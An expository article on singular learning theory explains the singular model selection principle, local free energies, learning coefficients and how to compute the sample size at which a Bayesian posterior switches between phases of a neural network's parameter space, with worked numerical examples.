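# The singular model selection principle and Bayesian phase transitions

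## What the principle says and the terms it uses

The singular model selection principle is a claim in Bayesian statistics about models, such as neural networks, whose parameter space contains very different kinds of solutions. Some regions contain simple solutions that fit the data roughly, and others contain complex solutions that fit it closely. According to the principle, the probability that Bayesian inference assigns to each region depends on a tradeoff between fit and complexity, and the importance of fit grows faster than that of complexity as the amount of data increases. With few samples, most of the probability is in a simple region with a higher loss. As the number of samples grows, the probability moves to more complex regions with a lower loss, sometimes so abruptly that a modest increase in data shifts nearly all of it.

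The principle belongs to singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed with his students and collaborators. It interests machine learning researchers because neural networks often learn in stages, with plateaus in the loss separated by sudden drops. Researchers conjecture that these stages are related to Bayesian phase transitions.

### From the likelihood to the free energy

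A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x \mid w)$, one for each setting $w$ of its $d$ parameters. In a neural network, $w$ lists all the weights. The data $x_1, \dots, x_n$ come from an unknown true distribution $q(x)$. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability that $p(\cdot \mid w)$ assigns to the whole data set. It is easiest to handle through the empirical loss,

$$L_n(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(x_i \mid w),$$

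because the likelihood then equals $e^{-nL_n(w)}$. The expected value of the same quantity under $q$ is the population loss $L(w)$. These are familiar objects: as Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, point out, mean squared error and cross-entropy are both losses of this kind.

A Bayesian starts with a prior $\varphi(w)$, a probability density over parameters before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior:

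$$p(w \mid D_n) = \frac{e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)}{Z_n}, \qquad Z_n = \int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The normalising constant $Z_n$ is the marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over the prior. The free energy is $F_n = -\log Z_n$, so a low free energy means that the model, including its prior, predicted the data well. The term "free energy" comes from physics. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) explains the correspondence, in which the minus log likelihood is the energy and the posterior is an equilibrium state. "Learning" here means the way the posterior changes as $n$ increases, which involves no optimiser. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*.

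Coin tosses illustrate why the marginal likelihood penalises complexity. Suppose one model fixes the chance of heads at one half, and another gives it a uniform prior between 0 and 1. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the flexible model at its best setting fits exactly as well as the fixed one. But the fixed model's marginal likelihood is about 8 times higher, because the flexible model puts most of its prior on biases that fit the tosses poorly. With 60 heads, the two marginal likelihoods are almost equal. With 65, the flexible model's is about 11 times higher, because its better fit outweighs the penalty for the extra parameter.

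Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the general reckoning for a well-behaved model with $d$ parameters and a single best setting $w_0$. The posterior concentrates in a ball around $w_0$ with a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$. The prior volume of that ball is of order $n^{-d/2}$, and minus its logarithm is $\frac{d}{2}\log n$. Hence

$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \frac{d}{2}\log n + O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ stands for a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as $n$ grows. Each parameter costs half a $\log n$.

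### The learning coefficient

The $d/2$ in this formula comes from the shape of the loss near its minimum, and other shapes give other values. For a minimum $w^*$ of the population loss, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon \to 0$, this volume shrinks like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, up to a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In Watanabe's work and much of what builds on it, the same kind of exponent is called the real log canonical threshold (RLCT).

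| Excess loss near the minimum | Parameters $d$ | Near-optimal volume | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 2 | $\pi\varepsilon$ | 1 |
| $w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free in $[-1,1]$ | 2 | $4\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | 2 | of order $\varepsilon^{1/2}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 1/2 |

A quadratic bowl in $d$ dimensions always has $\lambda = d/2$. A quartic minimum is flatter. When the tolerance falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the near-optimal interval for $w^2$ shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while that for $w^4$ only shrinks from 0.63 to 0.2. A flat valley, such as the one in the fourth row, has a free direction, along which the loss stays constant, and that direction adds nothing to $\lambda$. When the loss is locally a sum of squares, $\lambda$ is half the number of squares. In *Singular Learning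 Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet explained this to Filan using an example with ten parameters, where a minimum that uses all ten squares has $\lambda = 10/2$ and one that uses eight has $\lambda = 8/2$. The last row of the table has a worse kind of degeneracy, because two valleys cross at the origin and counting free directions cannot describe the crossing.

Lau and colleagues also interpret the coefficient as a description length. Specifying the near-optimal set takes roughly $\lambda$ more bits when the tolerance halves. A low coefficient means good parameters are plentiful, so a coarse description is enough to specify one.

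With $n$ samples, a parameter contributes appreciably to $Z_n$ only if its loss is within about $1/n$ of the minimum. The prior volume of such parameters is about $n^{-\lambda}$, which contributes $-\log n^{-\lambda} = \lambda \log n$ to the free energy. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation*, proved that the complexity part of the free energy is $\lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$ plus a constant. The integer $m$, called the multiplicity, accounts for the logarithmic factor in the volume. The principle relies on the fact that an expansion of the same form holds for each suitable region of parameter space, with that region's own lowest loss and its own coefficient.

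### Why regions of a neural network can compete

Lau and colleagues call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. That matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move. If it is degenerate, the parameters can move in some direction without changing the distribution to first order. A model that fails either condition is singular. Linear regression is the standard example of a regular model. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* lists layered neural networks, mixture models, Boltzmann machines and hidden Markov models among the singular models.

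A neural network is singular. In a network of ReLU units (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), for example, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet told Filan that this degeneracy alone would be a technicality, since it looks much the same all over the parameter space. The important degeneracies vary across the parameter space. When the outgoing weight of a hidden unit is zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the function. The network then behaves as a smaller network, and *Phase Transition in Machine Learning*, a short web page on the theory, describes its parameters as lying at a singularity of the larger one.

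In a singular model, unlike a regular one, the complexity of a solution depends on the data as well as on the architecture. A network with one hidden unit that computes $a\tanh(bx)$ is a simple example. If the true function is zero, the network fits it perfectly whenever $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. The loss near the origin then behaves like $a^2b^2$, and the learning coefficient is 1/2. If the true function is $\tanh(x)$, the optima are the two isolated points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The loss is approximately quadratic around each point, and the learning coefficient is 1.

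In a regular model, every minimum has the same coefficient, $d/2$. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that any remaining difference between minima comes from the local curvature, which appears in lower-order terms. The minimum favored by the posterior can still change as $n$ grows if the one with higher loss has a wider basin, but the difference in loss is offset only by a fixed constant, whereas in a singular model the offset grows in proportion to $\log n$.

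As an invented example, suppose region A has loss $L = 0.30$ and coefficient $\lambda = 1$, and region B has $L = 0.28$ and $\lambda = 2$. If we ignore terms of lower order than $\log n$, each region's free energy is $nL + \lambda\log n$, and the odds between the regions are the exponential of the difference in their free energies.

| Samples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Posterior odds |
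|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.6 | 37.2 | 14 to 1 for A |
| 300 | 95.7 | 95.4 | 1.3 to 1 for B |
| 1,000 | 306.9 | 293.8 | about 485,000 to 1 for B |

The difference in loss does not change with $n$, but its effect grows in proportion to $n$ and eventually outweighs a penalty that grows in proportion to $\log n$. Because the posterior depends exponentially on these terms, the change looks like a jump.

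A region can hold more posterior mass than another and still predict less well. *Phase Transition in Machine Learning* states that the balance that minimises free energy differs from the balance that minimises error on new data. In the example, the expected loss on a new sample within a region is about $L + \lambda/n$. At 100 samples, this loss is 0.31 for A and 0.30 for B, so B already predicts slightly better while A still holds most of the mass.

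### Where the principle comes from and how firm it is

The idea goes back to section 7.6 of Watanabe's book *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009), and he returns to it in section 9.4 of *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018). The name "internal model selection" comes from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), by Chen, Lau and colleagues. They compare regions inside one model by their marginal likelihood, which statisticians have long used to choose between separate models. Terminology still varies, and *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the term "singular learning process", while *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the regions "internal models".

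The free energy expansion is a theorem, under technical conditions, about the limit of large $n$. The principle applies it at finite $n$ to compare regions, which is an approximation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this tension and use sampling to check whether the predicted switch occurs. Murfet told Filan that nobody knows all the lower-order terms, and that in principle they could prevent the transitions even in toy systems.

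Chen and colleagues call the jumps universal in singular learning theory, whereas Elliott and colleagues write only that the posterior can jump. The weaker wording is safer. If the simplest region is also the most accurate, as when the one-unit network above has to learn the zero function, there is no trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, and so no reason to expect a switch from simple to complex.

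### Three meanings of "phase transition"

In this literature, a phase is a region of parameter space whose total posterior mass the analyst tracks, usually the region around one solution. A Bayesian phase transition occurs when one phase overtakes another in posterior mass as some quantity varies. That quantity is most often the sample size, but it can also be the prior, the true distribution or a temperature. Chen and colleagues distinguish a local transition, in which two phases swap places in the ranking, from a global one, in which the leading phase changes. The two phases in a local transition may both hold a negligible share of the mass, so it matters which kind of transition is being claimed.

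Researchers also use the term for events during training. The data set is then fixed, the number of gradient steps varies, and a single parameter vector changes instead of a distribution. Chen and colleagues call it a dynamical transition when training lingers near one critical point of the loss, typically on a plateau, and later reaches another with no other critical point in between. They state that the two kinds of transition are not necessarily related. For example, a high barrier between two regions can stop gradient descent but doesn't affect how much posterior mass each region holds.

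"Phase transition" is also used loosely for any sudden change in a metric, such as a jump in accuracy or the late leap in test performance known as grokking. Plotting such a change does not identify two regions or compare their free energies. A smooth curve is equally weak evidence that no transition occurred. Murfet told Filan about language models with roughly three million parameters whose training divides into four or five qualitatively different stages, most of which are hard to see in the loss curve.

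### The order of work

Elliott and colleagues describe a general strategy of understanding an idealised learning process mathematically, deriving predictions from it, and testing them on real training. For a suspected phase transition, this strategy has five steps.

1. Choose the phases, and write down which parameters belong to each.
2. Compute the lowest loss and the learning coefficient of each phase, by algebra where the model is small enough and by numerical estimate where it is not.
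3. Vary the sample size, the prior, the temperature or the true distribution in the formula, and find where the order of the free energies changes.
4. Sample the posterior on both sides of the predicted change and count how many samples fall in each phase.
5. Train the model with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, and compare its moves between plateaus with the Bayesian transitions.

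Sampling comes before training because, without it, an analyst whose training run disagrees with the formula can't tell from the run alone whether the fault lies in the large-$n$ approximation or in the analogy between Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

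## How to divide the parameter space into phases and compute their free energies

The invented example used $nL + \lambda\log n$ as the free energy of each region, A and B. Watanabe proved a formula of this kind for whole models, and a short argument extends it to regions of one model's parameter space. The version below mostly follows Chen and colleagues, who build on Watanabe's books.

### From one integral to a minimum over phases

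We divide a compact (closed and bounded) parameter space $W$ into phases by choosing finitely many compact regions $W_1, \dots, W_K$ whose interiors together cover $W$. Each phase must be describable by finitely many inequalities between analytic functions, and its interior must contain a point $w_\alpha^*$ that minimizes the population loss over that phase. Phases may overlap.

Next, split the prior. Choose smooth nonnegative weights $\rho_\alpha(w)$, each zero outside its own region, that add up to 1 at every point. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a partition of unity. The pieces $\varphi_\alpha = \rho_\alpha\varphi$ then add up to the original prior, and the marginal likelihood becomes a sum:

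$$Z_n = \sum_{\alpha=1}^K \int_{W_\alpha} e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi_\alpha(w)\,dw = \sum_{\alpha=1}^K e^{-F_{n,\alpha}}.$$

Here $F_{n,\alpha}$ is the local free energy of phase $\alpha$, and the phase's posterior occupancy is $e^{-F_{n,\alpha}}/Z_n$. Everything so far is exact. The weights are smooth because Watanabe's theorem assumes a smooth prior, and a sharp cut would make the prior discontinuous. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler version with disjoint phases and sharp cuts. Counting posterior samples also requires disjoint phases, since each sample has to belong to exactly one. The smooth and sharp versions differ only in how they assign the mass near the borders.

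Chen and colleagues rescale each piece of the prior to integrate to 1 before computing its local free energy, so they have to add back $v_\alpha = -\log V_\alpha$, where $V_\alpha$ is the prior mass of the piece. In the formula above, $F_{n,\alpha}$ already includes this term. If one phase has 1% of the prior and another has 10%, leaving out $v_\alpha$ changes the odds between them by a factor of ten.

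The sum of the $K$ terms is at least as large as its largest term and at most $K$ times as large. Taking minus the logarithm gives the bound that Watanabe uses:

$$\min_\alpha F_{n,\alpha} - \log K \;\le\; F_n \;\le\; \min_\alpha F_{n,\alpha}.$$

With $K$ phases, the smallest local free energy exceeds the total by at most $\log K$, which is 3.0 for 20 phases, however large $n$ is. In the example with regions A and B, the local free energies at 300 samples are 95.7 and 95.4, and the total is 94.9. At 1,000 samples they are 306.9 and 293.8, and the total equals the smaller one to several decimal places. The minimum is therefore a worse approximation near a transition, where the local free energies are close, so occupancies there should be computed from the full sum. The bound is also weak when there are very many phases. A network with 100 hidden units, each either used or unused, has $2^{100}$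 combinations, and counting each as a phase would make $\log K$ about 69.

The last step inserts Watanabe's expansion for each phase:

$$F_{n,\alpha} = nL_n(w_\alpha^*) + \lambda_\alpha\log n + T_{n,\alpha}.$$

The lower-order terms $T_{n,\alpha}$ consist of $-(m_\alpha - 1)\log\log n$ and a random remainder that is bounded in probability. Here $m_\alpha$ is the multiplicity of the phase.

Chen and colleagues fold everything after the $\log n$ term into a number $c_\alpha$ that they treat as constant, and usually replace the empirical loss by the population loss. This gives the working formula

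$$F_n \approx \min_\alpha\left[nL(w_\alpha^*) + \lambda_\alpha\log n + c_\alpha\right].$$

If two phases have the same loss, the first term cancels and, as Lee and colleagues point out, the lower-order terms decide between them.

Replacing $L_n$ by $L$ can introduce a substantial error, because the difference in total empirical loss between two solutions varies between data sets by an amount of order $\sqrt n$. Suppose that, in the same example, the log ratio of the probabilities that the two solutions assign to a sample has a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 300 samples, the total then has a standard deviation of 3.5 around its mean of 6, and a deviation of that size multiplies or divides the odds by about 30. The working formula describes a typical data set, and on a particular one the switch can come noticeably earlier or later.

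### Where the logarithmic terms come from

Watanabe's proof rests on a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964, called resolution of singularities. Write $K(w)$ for the excess of the loss over its minimum. According to the theorem, there are new coordinates $u$ in which, near each point, the excess loss is a single product of powers:

$$K = u_1^{2k_1}u_2^{2k_2}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}.$$

The change of coordinates scales volume by a factor that is also a product of powers, $|u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}|$, times a positive function. The learning coefficient is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ over all coordinates and all local pieces of the new space. The multiplicity $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that reach this value in one piece.

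| Excess loss | New coordinates | Values of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | none needed | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | none needed | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | $w_1=u_1,\ w_2=u_1u_2$ | 1 and infinity | 1 | 1 |

In the last row the loss becomes $u_1^2(1+u_2^2)$, which is $u_1^2$ times a positive factor. The change of coordinates multiplies volume by $|u_1|$, so $h_1 = 1$ and the value for $u_1$ is $(1+1)/2 = 1$. This agrees with the value $d/2$ for an ordinary quadratic minimum.

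The logarithmic factor in the near-optimal volume is $(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}$, which becomes the $\log\log n$ term when $\varepsilon = 1/n$. Treating $\log\log n$ as a constant is reasonable over realistic sample sizes, since it only grows from 1.9 at a thousand samples to 2.6 at a million. However, at a thousand samples, each unit of $m-1$ still changes the odds by a factor of about 7.

### What the expansion assumes

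The requirement that the minimiser lie inside its region is easy to violate. Suppose a single parameter has loss $w^2$ and a phase is the interval from 0.5 to 1. The loss is lowest at the edge $w=0.5$ and rises almost linearly from there, so the near-optimal volume is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and the apparent coefficient is 1. The only true minimum is at $w=0$, outside the phase, and has a coefficient of 1/2. The phase's free energy therefore describes the slope around a minimum in a neighbouring phase. Saddle points also fail the requirement, because parameters with lower loss lie arbitrarily close to them.

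The theory also assumes that the log likelihood ratio is an analytic function of the parameters, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point. ReLU networks have kinks, so analyticity has to be checked separately at each solution. Chen and colleagues study a toy autoencoder that compresses six inputs into two dimensions. Its 18 parameters are a two-dimensional vector and a bias for each input, and at many of its solutions the vectors form a regular polygon. The loss is analytic at many of the important polygons but not at the four-sided ones, so the theorem doesn't cover the expansion there.

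A more technical condition is relatively finite variance, which Lau and colleagues state in two parts. First, all the best parameters in a phase must give the same distribution. Second, there must be a constant $c>0$ such that, throughout the phase, the mean of $r$ is at least $c$ times the mean of $r^2$, where $r(x,w) = \log\frac{p(x\mid w_\alpha^*)}{p(x\mid w)}$ and $w_\alpha^*$ is one of the best parameters. This condition controls random fluctuations in the likelihood, and Watanabe notes that without it the free energy behaves differently for large $n$.

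The condition holds automatically if some parameter in the phase reproduces the true distribution exactly. But a phase with a higher minimum loss than another can't contain such a parameter, so this never applies to the simple, inaccurate phases that the posterior should favor at small $n$. The condition also holds near an isolated quadratic minimum, because the means of $r$ and $r^2$ both shrink quadratically there. In other cases the analyst has to check or assume the condition. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for networks trained on real data.

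The prior must be positive at the solution, or it changes the exponent. Jeffreys' prior, a standard default built from the Fisher information matrix, is zero at singularities. Watanabe notes that in a singular model this prior makes the learning coefficient at least $d/2$, which removes the advantage of degenerate solutions.

Finally, the samples are independent and $n$ goes to infinity while the model stays fixed. The remainder then stays bounded, but the bound depends on the model and may grow with its number of parameters. Watanabe remarks that even a huge data set is far from infinite for a deep network. For large networks this is probably the most serious gap, because inspecting a single solution cannot close it.

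### Choosing the regions

The theorem doesn't specify how to choose the phases. Chen and colleagues define each phase by the number of corners of the convex hull of the six vectors (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) and the number of positive biases. These counts are easy to compute, but they can split one connected family of equivalent solutions into two phases. In some four-sided solutions, one input has such a negative bias that its output never activates, so its vector can shrink almost to zero without changing the loss. Once the vector is short enough, the hull has only three corners.

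Another option is to group parameters by the function they compute. For example, a phase could contain all parameters whose outputs on a fixed set of inputs are within some tolerance of a target function's. Such a phase includes every symmetric copy of a solution. If a network has ten interchangeable hidden units that compute different functions, each solution has $10!$ copies, about 3.6 million, and a phase that surrounds only one of them understates the natural logarithm of the mass by about 15. This error cancels when the solutions being compared have equally many copies, but solutions with unused or duplicated units may have a different number.

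Lau and colleagues define a region as a ball around a known solution. They require the centre to be at least as degenerate as any other point in the ball with the same loss, because the most degenerate point determines the coefficient $\lambda$ for the whole ball. With the loss $w_1^2w_2^4$, a ball of radius 0.3 around $(0, 0.5)$ has $\lambda = 1/2$. Increasing the radius to 0.6 includes part of the line $w_2=0$, which lowers $\lambda$ to 1/4.

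A region can also be too small for the amount of data. Posterior samples in a phase typically have an excess loss of about $\lambda/n$, and the region must be large enough to contain them. In the toy autoencoder, the pentagon has $\lambda = 7$, so at $n = 300$ this excess is about 0.023. That is slightly more than the 0.021 by which the pentagon's loss exceeds the hexagon's, so the two phases are hard to tell apart by loss. Chen and colleagues report that their classification of posterior samples becomes increasingly uncertain below $n = 400$.

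Regions that are too large can hide transitions. If one phase contained both A and B from the invented example, the switch between them would happen inside that phase, and the analyst would not see it. A single pair of $L$ and $\lambda$ would also describe the combined phase badly on one side of the switch.

### When counting dimensions is enough

A solution is minimally singular if, in suitable local coordinates, the excess loss is a sum of squares that uses only $r$ of the $d$ coordinates. In that case, $\lambda = r/2$ and $m = 1$. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves $\lambda$ unchanged, so the analyst can use whichever coordinates make $r$ easiest to count.

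Rotating all six of the hexagon's vectors together doesn't change the loss, so one direction among its 18 parameters is free and $\lambda = 17/2 = 8.5$. The pentagon leaves one input unused. That input's bias can be any negative number and its vector can be anything sufficiently short, which frees three more directions and gives $\lambda = 14/2 = 7$. In a variant of the pentagon, the unused input has a positive bias. The bias must equal 1/12 and the vector must be zero, so those three directions are no longer free and $\lambda$ is again 8.5.

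Counting fails when the loss is flat to second order in some direction but not constant along it. The simplest case is $w^4$. Its minimum is an isolated point with $\lambda = 1/4$, but its second derivative vanishes there, which suggests a free direction. Counting also fails where two valleys cross, as in $w_1^2w_2^2$.

There is a practical check for analytic losses. Let $r$ be the rank of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at the solution, and let $f$ be the dimension of the set of equally good parameters around it. Then

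$$\frac{r}{2} \le \lambda \le \frac{d-f}{2}.$$

If $r + f = d$, the two bounds agree and the count is exact. For $w^4$ the bounds are 0 and 1/2, so finding the exact value takes more work.

Some of that work can be done with rules that Watanabe lists. If the excess loss is a sum of terms in separate groups of parameters, their coefficients add, so six squares plus a quartic in a seventh parameter give $3 + 1/4$. If it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs. If a complicated loss is bounded above and below by constant multiples of a simpler one, the two losses have the same coefficient. With such rules, mathematicians have found learning coefficients for mixture models, deep linear networks and several other families. For a general large network, researchers usually estimate the coefficient numerically by sampling.

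### An exact algorithm for two parameters

*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) automates the calculation for models with two parameters. The method first replaces the excess loss with a polynomial that stays within constant multiples of it near the solution. For a regression network whose output is a polynomial in its inputs, the replacement can be the sum of the output's squared coefficients when the true function is zero.

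The algorithm plots each term of the polynomial as a point given by its exponents, so $x^2y^4$ becomes $(2,4)$. It then adds the quadrant above and to the right of each point and takes the convex hull, which is called the Newton polygon. In suitable coordinates, if the diagonal first meets this polygon at $(\delta,\delta)$, the coefficient $\lambda$ is $1/\delta$. For $x^2y^4$ they meet at $(4,4)$, so $\lambda = 1/4$, as before.

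Without this proviso, the polygon can give the wrong coefficient. The loss $(y-x)^2$ is zero along the whole line $y=x$ and has $\lambda = 1/2$. But its exponents are $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$, so the diagonal meets its polygon at $(1,1)$, which would give $\lambda = 1$. Replacing $y$ by $y+x$ turns the polynomial into $y^2$, which gives the correct value. Earlier methods could need infinitely many such substitutions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that fewer than $(d_y+\frac12)d_x$ steps are enough, where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the polynomial's degrees in each variable.

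The algorithm was tested on networks that reuse one two-parameter weight matrix in every layer. With squaring as the activation function, the coefficient at the origin falls from 3/4 with one layer to 1/4 with two and 3/124 with five, while $d/2$ is always 1. Sampling estimates made with one fixed choice of settings were below the exact values every time, by 10% with one layer and 75% with five.

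For free energies, however, the absolute error matters. The reported estimates were off by at most 0.11, which changes the free energy by less than 1 at a thousand samples. In a network with a coefficient of 100, a 10% error would change the free energy by 69 at the same sample size.

The algorithm accepts only polynomials with rational coefficients, and Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no method for more than two parameters that avoids a full resolution of singularities. For larger networks, they suggest freezing all but two weights and using the algorithm to compute exact values for calibrating sampling.

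### What the constant contains

For a minimally singular solution, a direct calculation with the population loss gives

$$c_\alpha = -\frac r2\log 2\pi - \log\int_S \frac{\varphi(w)}{\sqrt{\det H_\perp(w)}}\,dw.$$

Here $S$ is the set of best parameters in the phase, and $H_\perp$ is the Hessian restricted to the $r$ directions perpendicular to $S$. The constant therefore depends on the prior density along $S$, the size of $S$, and how steeply the loss rises around it. For example, if the loss is $\frac a2w_1^2$, with $w_2$ free, and the prior is uniform on the square $[-1,1]^2$, the constant is $-0.23$ for $a=1$ and $2.08$ for $a=100$, while $\lambda$ is $1/2$ in both cases. On real data there is also a random part that varies between data sets.

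If the minimum is isolated and quadratic, $S$ is a single point and the formula reduces to the classical Laplace approximation, with the full Hessian. Lau and colleagues criticise two 2018 papers that applied this approximation to neural networks. At a degenerate minimum, the determinant of the full Hessian is zero, so its logarithm is undefined. At worse singularities, the constant depends on the details of the resolution, and nobody has computed it for most models.

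Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are not well understood and keep only the prior density at the solution. With a standard Gaussian prior this amounts to $\frac12\|w_\alpha^*\|^2$, apart from a term that all phases share. The value is 6.38 for the hexagon and at least 3.62 for the pentagon, because the pentagon's unused bias can be any negative number. The difference of 2.75 favours the pentagon by a factor of about 16. But the hexagon also has three more quadratic directions, which contribute $-\frac32\log 2\pi = -2.76$ before their steepness is taken into account. The omitted terms could therefore be as large as the prior term.

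They estimate that, between about 200 and 1,000 samples, differences in the constants matter roughly a tenth as much as differences in the learning coefficient, but can still be significant. The ratio is higher for the pentagon and the hexagon. At 600 samples, the difference in their learning coefficients contributes $1.5\log 600 = 9.6$, and the prior term alone is more than a quarter of that.

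## How to find the sample size at which the posterior switches

The working formula gives each phase a local free energy of $nL + \lambda\log n + c$. For two phases A and B, let $\Delta L = L_B - L_A$, $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$ and $\Delta c = c_B - c_A$. A phase's occupancy is proportional to $e^{-F}$, so the log odds of A against B are

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = F_{n,B} - F_{n,A} \approx n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c.$$

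The critical sample size $n_c$ is the value of $n$ at which the two phases hold equal mass:

$$n\,\Delta L + \Delta\lambda\log n + \Delta c = 0.$$

Chen and colleagues solve this equation for real $n$ and round to the nearest integer.

### Solving the equation

Suppose B has the lower loss and the higher learning coefficient, and the constants are equal. The equation becomes

$$\frac{n}{\log n} = -\frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L} = R.$$

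The ratio $R$ is the extra complexity of B per unit of loss saved. In the invented example, A has a loss of 0.30 and a coefficient of 1, and B has a loss of 0.28 and a coefficient of 2, so $R = 50$. The easiest way to solve the equation by hand is to rewrite it as $n = R\log n$ and substitute repeatedly. Starting from 1,000, this gives 345, 292, 284 and 282, where it settles. The critical sample size grows slightly faster than $R$. Halving the loss difference would double $R$ to 100 and raise the critical sample size to 647.

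A solution doesn't always exist. For $n > 1$, the function $n/\log n$ falls to a minimum of $e \approx 2.72$ at $n = e$, then rises without limit. If $R$ is below $e$, the posterior favors B at every sample size. If $R$ is above $e$, there are two solutions, but one is below $n = e$, where the large-$n$ formula doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues state that, when B has the lower loss, a solution exists if and only if $\Delta\lambda > 0$. This omits the requirement that $R$ be at least $e$, but their toy autoencoder meets it, with $R$ about 73 for the pentagon and the hexagon.

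If the constants are unequal, the equation becomes $n = R(\log n + \Delta c/\Delta\lambda)$, which the same substitution solves. The condition for a crossing becomes $R\,e^{\Delta c/\Delta\lambda} > e$. A positive $\Delta c$ favours A and delays the switch. In the toy autoencoder, the prior term moves the predicted crossing from $n = 445$ to $n = 601$.

### Which differences produce a switch

The table assumes that B's loss is no higher than A's. If it is higher, swap the labels.

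| Loss of B | Coefficient of B | Equal constants | What unequal constants can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Higher | A leads, then B, if $R > e$ | Move the switch, remove it, or add an earlier one from B to A |
| Lower | Equal | B always leads | If $\Delta c > 0$, A leads until $n = \Delta c/(-\Delta L)$ |
| Lower | Lower | B always leads | If $\Delta c$ is large enough, A leads at small $n$ |
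| Equal | Higher | A always leads | If $\Delta c < 0$, B can lead at small $n$ |

The first row is the standard case of the singular model selection principle. In the last row, the posterior can switch from B to the simpler phase A. Whether such switches occur in training is a separate question.

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use these cases to predict how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. They train small transformers to solve linear regression problems from examples in the input, drawing the problems from a fixed set of $M$ tasks. A transformer can approximate ridge regression, which works for any task, or a specialised solution that relies on memorising the $M$ tasks.

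With few tasks, Carroll and colleagues expect the specialised solution to have both the lower loss and the lower coefficient, so ridge regression should never have the greater posterior weight. With an intermediate number, the specialised solution still has the lower loss but has a higher coefficient, so ridge regression should have the greater weight at first and the specialised solution later. With many tasks, the specialised solution lowers the loss only slightly and has a much higher coefficient, so the posterior should switch only at a very large $n$. Carroll and colleagues assume that the lower-order terms cancel, and they acknowledge that any difference between those terms would affect the posterior odds, especially at small $n$.

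### A one-parameter example

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the approximation is and how gradual a switch can be. The prior is flat on $[-2, 2]$. Phase A is the interval from $-2$ to 0, with loss $0.001 + (w+1)^4$, and phase B is the interval from 0 to 2, with loss $(w-1)^2$. B's minimum has lower loss (0 against 0.001), but A's is flatter ($\lambda = 1/4$ against $1/2$). For now, we use the population loss in the posterior instead of the empirical loss, to leave out chance.

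From about ten samples onwards, almost none of the mass lies near the ends of the intervals, so the integrals can run over the whole line. The prior density is the same in both phases and cancels, which leaves

$$Z_A = e^{-0.001n}\int e^{-nx^4}dx = 1.813\,n^{-1/4}e^{-0.001n}, \qquad Z_B = \int e^{-nx^2}dx = 1.772\,n^{-1/2}.$$

The log odds of A against B are therefore

$$\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = -0.001n + 0.25\log n + 0.0225.$$

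The three terms are $n\Delta L$, $\Delta\lambda\log n$ and $\Delta c$. The last is almost zero because the two numerical factors happen to be nearly equal.

| Samples | Log odds of A against B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 64% |
| 100 | 1.07 | 75% |
| 250 | 1.15 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 68% |
| 1,911 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | 27% |
| 5,000 | −2.85 | 5% |
| 10,000 | −7.67 | 0.05% |

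The crossing is at $n = 1{,}911$, or about 1,885 without the constant. But the switch is gradual. A never has more than 76% of the posterior mass, and its share doesn't fall to 10% until about 4,300 samples.

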